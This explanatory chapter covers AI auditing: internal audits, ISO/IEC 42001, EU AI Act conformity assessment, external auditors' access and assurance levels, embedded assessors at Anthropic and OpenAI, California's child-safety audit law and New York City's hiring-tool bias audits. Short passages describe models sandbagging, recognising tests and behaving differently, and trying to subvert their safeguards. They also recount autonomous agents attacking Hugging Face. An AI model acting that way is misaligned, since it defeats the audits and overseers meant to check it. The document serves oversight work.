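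Each month, the agency could have a second reviewer who hasn't seen the tool's score decide a sample of rejected appeals again. If this cut D from 9 to 3, the risk priority number would fall to 96. But just as many families would wrongly lose their appeals until the agency acted on what the second reviewer found. To make the failure less likely, the agency could also hide the score from the first reviewer. If that halved L, the number would fall to 48.

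Multiplying the scores can also mislead. A fatal failure that is rare and easy to spot (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) ranks below a moderate nuisance (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), so a team should examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total. The scores are judgements, and another team might choose different ones. The list of failures matters more than the scores. A software company might easily leave appeals off it because its client handles them, so the auditor should ask the client's complaints staff, and people who have been through an appeal, what it should include.

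### Where internal auditors sit

Internal auditors need wide access as well as separation from the product team. In financial auditing, one of the models Raji and colleagues use, internal auditors typically have unrestricted access to information, people and records across the company, including outsourced work. The head of internal audit decides how much evidence a conclusion needs.

SMACTR doesn't specify whom the auditors report to. In well-run companies, the head of internal audit usually reports findings to the board of directors, often through a committee of directors who don't manage the business, and answers to the chief executive only for administrative matters. This makes it harder for an executive to suppress an unfavourable report about a favourite product, and gives the auditors someone to turn to when a team refuses to hand over its records.

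The records for an internal audit of an AI system should include logs of what the live system did, a history of model versions, the training data, and complaints and appeals. Interviews matter just as much, and staff will speak more freely if their manager isn't in the room.

The main advantage of an internal audit is early access. External auditors often start after launch and, as Raji and colleagues point out, may be able to study only the model's outputs, because companies guard training data as a trade secret. The hospital that opened its records to Obermeyer and colleagues was an exception, and a few AI companies now give outside assessors more access. An internal auditor can trace a bad result back to the meeting where someone chose the dataset and recommend changes to how the company builds all its products.

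Internal auditors' closeness to the company also weakens their audits. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests, and warn that audits can turn into "reputation management". An auditor who wants a valuable contract cancelled may later need a promotion from the executive who won it. Reporting to the board reduces this pressure but can't remove it, because directors want successful products too.

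Management also tends to control the scope. SMACTR begins once somebody has decided to audit a system, and Raji and colleagues leave the choice of systems to each organisation, so a company could follow every stage carefully and still never audit its most dangerous product. The criteria are the company's own principles, which can be so vague that almost any product would satisfy them.

Finally, companies rarely publish the findings of internal audits. Raji and colleagues hope these audits will produce documents that external auditors can use later, but this will help only if the company hands the documents over.

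### What happens in practice

Evidence on how companies carry out internal AI audits is limited. In a 2025 literature review, Verma and colleagues report that organisations conduct these audits in different ways, which gives outsiders another reason to doubt the audits.

The documents are often poor as well. According to the same review, developers tend to see record-keeping as slow, optional and unnecessary, especially when they work on several projects at once. Many organisations also lack good logs of what their systems do, and datasets from outside suppliers can contain unrecorded labelling errors. An auditor following SMACTR would encounter these problems at the third stage, and might spend much of the audit reconstructing decisions from people's memories.

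None of this establishes whether internal audits make products safer. A company could help answer that by publishing how often its auditors delayed, changed or stopped a product.

Courts could give public bodies a reason to keep better records. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, and proposes a rule called "deference to audit". Judges reviewing a decision would check whether the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of just trusting the agency's expertise. The agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The dossier is the most useful part of the proposal. Judges would need to see the evidence as well as the audit's conclusion, because an agency has more reason to want a favourable audit if it helps the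 agency win in court.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems manage AI throughout their operations. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, and considers how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must carry out internal audits at planned intervals, choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, and report the results to the relevant managers. Senior management then reviews how the organisation manages AI, and the organisation corrects any failures to meet the standard and looks for their causes.

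An annex to the standard lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which it needs and must justify leaving any out. One control is to give interested parties a way to report a system's adverse impacts, and those parties could include a family that the child abuse tool had flagged. Another is to have a plan for telling users about incidents, but the users of that tool are caseworkers, so the organisation could meet this control without telling any families. The standard doesn't require the organisation to reverse a wrong decision or pay compensation.

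An outside certification body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate, which is evidence that the organisation has a working system for managing AI. An auditor would still need to test outcomes to find out whether a particular product treats people well.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require most providers of high-risk AI systems to assess their own compliance. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk systems include tools for hiring and for deciding on welfare benefits, as well as AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Before selling or using such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data,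 record-keeping and human oversight.

Article 17 of the Act also requires the provider to have a quality management system. This is a set of written policies and procedures for designing and testing the AI system, managing data and risks, monitoring the AI system after its release, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. It must also set out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

Most providers will use a procedure called internal control. *Annex VI* of the Act sets out three checks:

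1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the monitoring after release match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, whereas SMACTR doesn't specify who signs. Verma and colleagues write that the Act requires developers to establish an internal audit, but Annex VI requires less. It assigns all three checks to "the provider" and doesn't require the people who do them to be separate from the people who built the system. The checks also don't cover whether harmed people can get a remedy. Other parts of the Act cover the rights to complain and to receive an explanation.

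*Article 43* determines which systems an outside body must assess. The biometric systems in the table are those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including welfare benefits), law enforcement, migration, justice | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
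| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the safety law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards written at the European Commission's request. Once one is published in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. Common specifications are a substitute for harmonised standards.

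An independent organisation called a notified body assesses the remaining biometric systems under *Annex VII*. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality management system. When the biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to the dates in the table because the standards were late and some countries had not set up the required authorities. It also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before. For regulated products, it confirms that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself force a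 manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If the product's own safety law lets the manufacturer self-assess by following harmonised standards, it can still do so if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

Most of the standards have not been published yet. The European standards bodies published the first one, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. If neither the other standards nor common specifications are ready by December 2027, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body. Providers of hiring and welfare systems will assess themselves whether or not these are ready.

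The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version indefinitely without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a benefits agency could use an older system for almost four more years before these rules apply to it.

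A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, notes an exception for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the systems that providers now assess themselves. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. It will struggle to judge how well internal control has worked if providers do not share their assessments.

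## What external auditors can see at AI companies

A company's own auditors can usually read its documents and question its staff. External auditors see what the public sees, plus whatever extra access the company grants or the law requires. At the leading AI developers, that extra access has ranged from a connection to a single model up to a desk in the office and a login to internal tools.

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives a helpline number to anyone who mentions suicide, that customers use the same model the company tested for safety, and that staff read every report of harm to a user within two days of receiving it, then act on it. An auditor needs a different kind of access to check each claim.

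### From the product to the company's records

Anyone with an account can test the helpline claim. The auditor writes conversations in which a user mentions suicide and counts how often the number appears. If it appears in all 300, the auditor can be fairly confident that the chatbot fails less than about 1% of the time, because a chatbot with a 1% failure rate would pass 300 independent tests only about once in 20 attempts:

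(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

A failure rate just under 1% could mean almost 10,000 failures in a million conversations. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which the auditor can't check without seeing real ones.

Developers sometimes give auditors more access than customers get. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Tests like these can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it can't, because a more skilful tester might have drawn the ability out.

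An auditor has to examine a model more closely to check that it is the same one customers use. Access is grey-box if auditors can see part of a model's inner workings and white-box if they can see all of them, including the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal for auditing AI developers includes both kinds of access, suggest that auditors take a statistical signature of the model they examined and compare it with the one in use. Seeing inside a model also helps auditors investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. An auditor who reads only the model's answers may not know whether it would behave as well outside a test.

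To check whether staff read complaints, an auditor needs access to the company's documents, logs, staff and incident records, because examining the model can't show this. The documents set out the procedure, and the logs show when each complaint arrived and who opened it. Staff can explain why they skipped a step, and the incident records show what the company decided to do. An outsider could submit a complaint through the public form and time the reply, but that wouldn't show how the company handled anyone else's complaint.

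Incident records can also leave out reports that the company never classified as incidents. A company might receive 4,000 reports from users in a year and classify 40 of them as incidents. An auditor who reads only those 40 files could find that staff handled every one well, and never see the 3,960 that someone closed on arrival. To check how a company treats people who report harm, the auditor should draw their own sample from the full list of reports.

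Records and staff also matter for more unusual dangers. In July 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught this by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. For example, a company might not monitor every place where its own staff use the model, or it might respond badly when its monitoring detects something.

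### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combined access, time and method into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At a higher level, the auditor has seen more and taken less on trust, so readers can have more confidence in the conclusion. Each level in the table includes the access of the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they can detect | Cost |
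|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; safety documents; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good test results; policies that staff ignore | $1 million or more |
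| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; computing hardware; sites and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

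At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on the company's statements for anything they can't test. After three weeks of work, they might conclude that they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and might confirm that staff followed the rules for releasing a model. They still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

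AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were extremely high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, like checking that the United States and China were both keeping an AI safety agreement. Several audit teams would work separately, inspect buildings without warning and pay rewards to whistleblowers.

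Brundage and colleagues recommended that audits of advanced AI start at AAL-1, and that the leading companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they regarded AAL-1 as the highest level existing practice had reached. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders began investing soon.

They also want an audit report to list the conditions its conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when one of them stops being true, because a company can change its model or the software around it within days.

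The scheme is useful mainly because it makes auditors state what they took on trust. Several of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which themselves assess AI companies, so they have practical experience but also an interest in seeing such work grow. A high level doesn't show which harms the auditors looked for. An AAL-2 audit could focus on model theft and not examine any user reports. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could check how a company handles such reports, because it is the first to include information on past incidents. Even then, the auditor would have to ask for the reports that never became incidents.

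### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders unusually deep access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators working inside it. He pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" that month, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

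Anthropic's arrangement began in October with six people from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave them equipment and workspace. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions about the risks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

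OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. It has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
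- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes many of the terms, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and called the partners credible. But he thought it fell short of Altman's promise, and he compared Goodfire's part to contract work. Transluce agrees about the access, which *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls "not comparable" to an employee's.

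The terms differ considerably, even between assessors at the same company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools and systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
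| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with limits on using what staff say | One public report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

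The limits on talking to staff drew the sharpest criticism. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research can speak to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

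Apollo Research also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions. This rule may protect OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also discourage an assessor from pursuing a true but undocumented account.

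Transluce must ask OpenAI for any access beyond the agreed list, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report, including any results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

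None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers how the company handles reports from people its products have harmed. OpenAI chose to begin with models during training and internal use, so the assessors will look mainly at what happens before a model is released to the public.

### Redaction, publication and the power to end the work

Until recently, Anthropic had more control over what METR published. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, although METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had little to reveal.

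METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a much harder test of the new arrangement. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

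METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. This is a safeguard because readers know that something is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't tell whether another expert would have read it differently.

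Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, no information important to METR's conclusions was redacted. Deeper access may lead to more redaction, since a company that shows an auditor its most valuable secrets has more to remove from the report. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

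OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before outside assessors publish them. This is part of the seven principles for outside assessments that it issued in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often accept such delays, because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify if the finding is that the company has been ignoring users' complaints.

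Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily. Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has whenever it likes. That was a month before METR's new access began, but the weakness is hard to remove without a law or a binding contract. Anthropic can end METR's access, unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors. Removing METR after promising ongoing access would embarrass Anthropic, but it might accept the embarrassment if METR were about to publish something worse.

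Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models.

At OpenAI, the assessments by Apollo Research and Transluce simply end. Transluce and OpenAI intend to start a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful in its first report, even if it is unpaid.

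### Adam's Law

A law can give auditors access that a company can't withdraw. California's Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots (chatbots that can meet a user's social needs). The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies the requirement to operators that allow users under 18 but, until 2032, exempts those with revenue below $500 million in the previous year.

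The audits will check whether an operator is following the rest of the law, most of which applies from 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must have a procedure for responding to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging disordered eating, simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be human. By default, a child can chat for no more than two hours a day, and only a parent can change the limit.

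An operator that already has a chatbot on the market must complete its first audit by 1 January 2029. One that launches its first chatbot after that date needs an audit before the launch. Audits then follow every two years. The operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial change if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The operator therefore has some control over the timing, since an optimistic assessment can postpone an audit until the next regular one.

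Auditors can see all the documentation reasonably necessary for their work. The operator can make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't expressly give them access to the model's inner workings or a right to interview staff.

The auditors' report must state whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the law. It must also describe the steps taken to reduce risks, the tests of whether those steps worked, the operator's internal controls and any material departures from the law. The audit is therefore mostly a test of the operator's controls. An auditor could also test the chatbot directly, but the law doesn't require it.

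The bill contains two versions of the audit section. Which one takes effect depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors, becomes law by 1 January 2027. The timetable and the main contents of the report are the same in both. The version that applies without AB 1405 adds its own rules on independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

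The full report goes to the operator, which must keep it for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. The operator sends a summary to California's Attorney General within 30 business days and posts a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can demand the full report "for cause", but the operator can redact trade secrets and private information, and the copy remains confidential. The public will therefore mostly rely on a summary that the audited company wrote.

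The law doesn't require auditors to examine reports from harmed children or their families. Operators must provide a public way to report child safety incidents, and auditors must describe the controls for it. But auditors don't have to state how many reports the operator received, what the reports alleged, how the operator responded, or whether the families thought the response was adequate.

Suppose a father reports that a chatbot has been encouraging his 14-year-old daughter to starve herself. The operator sends an automatic acknowledgement, but nobody reads the message. An auditor could truthfully write that the operator has a reporting mechanism and acknowledges every report. If the operator's policy promised that a person would read each report within two days, the auditor would have to check whether staff did so, which means an operator that promises less would have an easier audit.

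A conscientious auditor could still do much better. The law entitles auditors to the documentation they reasonably need, which arguably includes the incident reports. It also requires an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot to notify a parent if practicable and to preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. An auditor could sample these cases and check whether each family heard from the operator, and how soon.

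From 2028, people will also be able to complain to the Attorney General through a separate public channel. The law doesn't direct the Attorney General to pass these complaints to auditors. That is a missed opportunity, because an auditor could compare them with the operator's records to find reports that the operator received and ignored.

A child who suffers actual harm because an operator broke certain rules can sue for compensation, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Those rules include the ones on responding to self-harm and on what a chatbot may say to a child. A family can't use this part of the law to sue merely because an operator failed to provide the required reporting mechanism, but public prosecutors can sue over that failure. The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

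Another bill, AB 2023, would have given outsiders more information. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes annual audits, with every report going to the Attorney General in confidence. Qualified researchers could have studied anonymised data from the audits and compared operators. As the analysis describes it, the bill didn't require anyone to interview families either.

### Severe risks and everyday harms

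The embedded assessors are studying whether AI could escape its developers' control, while Adam's Law deals with harm to children who are using chatbots now. Auditors, access and political attention are scarce, and people disagree about which kind of harm should come first.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people", miss the main ways in which risks arise, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites New York City's law on auditing hiring tools as one whose scope is too narrow to change what employers do. The warning fits the arrangements at OpenAI quite well. A company could truthfully advertise four respected outside assessors while nobody independent checks what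 happens when a mother reports that its chatbot encouraged her son to harm himself.

People who want to put severe risks first argue that mistakes in handling them could be irreversible. A company can correct a wrongful refusal or compensate a family, however inadequately, but nobody could remedy humanity's loss of control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that some researchers and industry leaders consider this risk urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. They became more worried after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

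Severe risks can also be harder for outsiders to notice. Apollo Research points out that some of the worst may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. No customer could complain at that stage, whereas victims of everyday harms can go to a journalist, a regulator or a court. If only a few people have the skill and clearance to examine an unreleased model, it makes sense for them to spend their time on severe risks.

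Everyday harms can also be hard to see from outside, which weakens the argument about visibility. A harmed person may not know that an AI system was involved, and a child may be too frightened or ill to report anything. People who do complain each know about one case, so only the company can see that 500 people have reported the same problem. Outsiders therefore need access to the company's records for everyday harms as well.

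Severe risks are also difficult to audit in practice. Cotra supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can already check whether a company answered a complaint and whether the answer was true. An audit of complaints could therefore produce dependable results sooner, though this doesn't make complaints more important than loss of control.

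Brundage and colleagues want auditing as a whole to cover both. Their four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and a category that includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. They accept that a single audit may focus on one area if other audits cover the rest.

That division of labour seems sensible, because the two jobs need different people. An assessor looking for signs of deception in a training run needs machine-learning expertise and access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. Someone auditing complaints needs experience of casework and safeguarding, and careful rules for handling private conversations, but rarely needs to see a model's weights. A company could therefore bring in a separate auditor to read its harm reports without taking time from the assessors studying loss of control.

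## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The required audit is very narrow. It mainly compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The city adopted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

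### What employers have to do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or statistics to produce a score, ranking or recommendation about a person. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview could therefore argue that it doesn't need an audit.

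The employer must make sure the audit happens, but the software supplier may arrange it. In one of the rule's examples, the supplier collects hiring records from several employers and gives them to an auditor. An employer can rely on a pooled audit like this if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data instead, and the published summary must explain where that data came from. The auditor can't have been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool, and can't work for the employer or the supplier or have a financial interest in either.

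Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. It also gives the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the notice must say which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can put the notice on its website or in the job advertisement instead of writing to each candidate. Candidates can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The employer has 30 days to answer.

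The notice to candidates must explain how to request an alternative selection process if one is available, but DCWP's rule doesn't require employers to provide one. A candidate who wants a person to read their CV may therefore have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates candidates' rights when it says the notice informs them of a right to "opt out".

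### The impact ratio

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

selection rate = number selected from a group / number of applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool screens 200 women and 100 men, and selects 40 of the women and 30 of the men for interview:

women's selection rate = 40 / 200 = 0.20

men's selection rate = 30 / 100 = 0.30

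women's impact ratio = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

The tool selected women at two-thirds the rate of men. At the men's rate, 60 women would have got an interview, 20 more than did.

The auditor calculates the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The combinations can reveal differences that don't show up in the broader groups. In DCWP's example of a tool that screens CVs, the ratio for women is 0.98, which looks nearly equal, but the ratio for Black men is 0.81 compared with White men, the group with the highest selection rate.

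That example also contains an error. The table for race and ethnicity lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, but the figures in the table of combined groups add up to 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selected. The totals for every other group agree. With the second pair of figures, the Hispanic impact ratio would be 0.84 instead of the published 0.97. An inspector who only checked that an employer had posted the right tables would miss a mistake like this.

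The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, and DCWP confirms in its FAQ that employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.07, and keep using the tool. US federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city uses the same calculation as those guidelines but left out the threshold.

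Ordinary discrimination law still applies. Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law* (2023) explains that DCWP refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A low impact ratio is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because applicants in one group may have had more relevant experience.

### Scored tools and small groups

Some tools only score applicants, and the employer decides whom to select. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

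An impact ratio based on the median score can conceal a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1.00. The employer then interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, 18 men and 2 women. The women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11, but the auditor doesn't have to calculate it.

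Small groups are another problem because one person can change their ratios substantially. DCWP's example of a scored tool covers 168 people, including four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the men scored above the median, for a ratio of 1.00, and two of the women did, for a ratio of 0.67. An article on the legal website JD Supra sensibly advises caution about ratios from such small samples.

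An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. The cut-off depends on the group's share of the data, but a ratio is unreliable when the number of people in the group is small. In a data set of 168 people, a group of four makes up 2.4%, so the auditor has to include its ratio. The CV-screening example has 41 Native American applicants out of 2,571, or 1.6%, so the auditor could omit their ratio even though the group is about ten times as large. Setting a minimum group size, or publishing a margin of error with each ratio, would make more sense.

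### Employers that posted nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the postings the law requires, searching as a job applicant might. Of the 391 employers the students checked, 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

Some of the other 95% may have been within the law, either because they used no automated tool or because they gave it too little weight for the law to apply. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Researchers can't distinguish an employer that has nothing to publish from one that is hiding a biased tool without seeing how each makes its hiring decisions. The "null" in the study's title refers to this ambiguity.

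The audits that employers do post may also be unrepresentative. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reasoned that employers were more likely to publish favourable results and withhold those that showed bias. A published audit can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may advise that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than complying. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, and an employer pays only if the city notices the violation.

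*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines 116 published audits and describes problems including missing demographic data, unclear pooling of records from different employers, reliance on test data, and measures that don't match how employers use the tools. The audits are also hard to find. The City of New York's *Community Equity Priority Data Profiles* acknowledges that there is no central place where employers publish them and no standard process for carrying them out.

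### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of DCWP's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the audit concluded that DCWP had not designed or implemented an effective system for enforcing the law.

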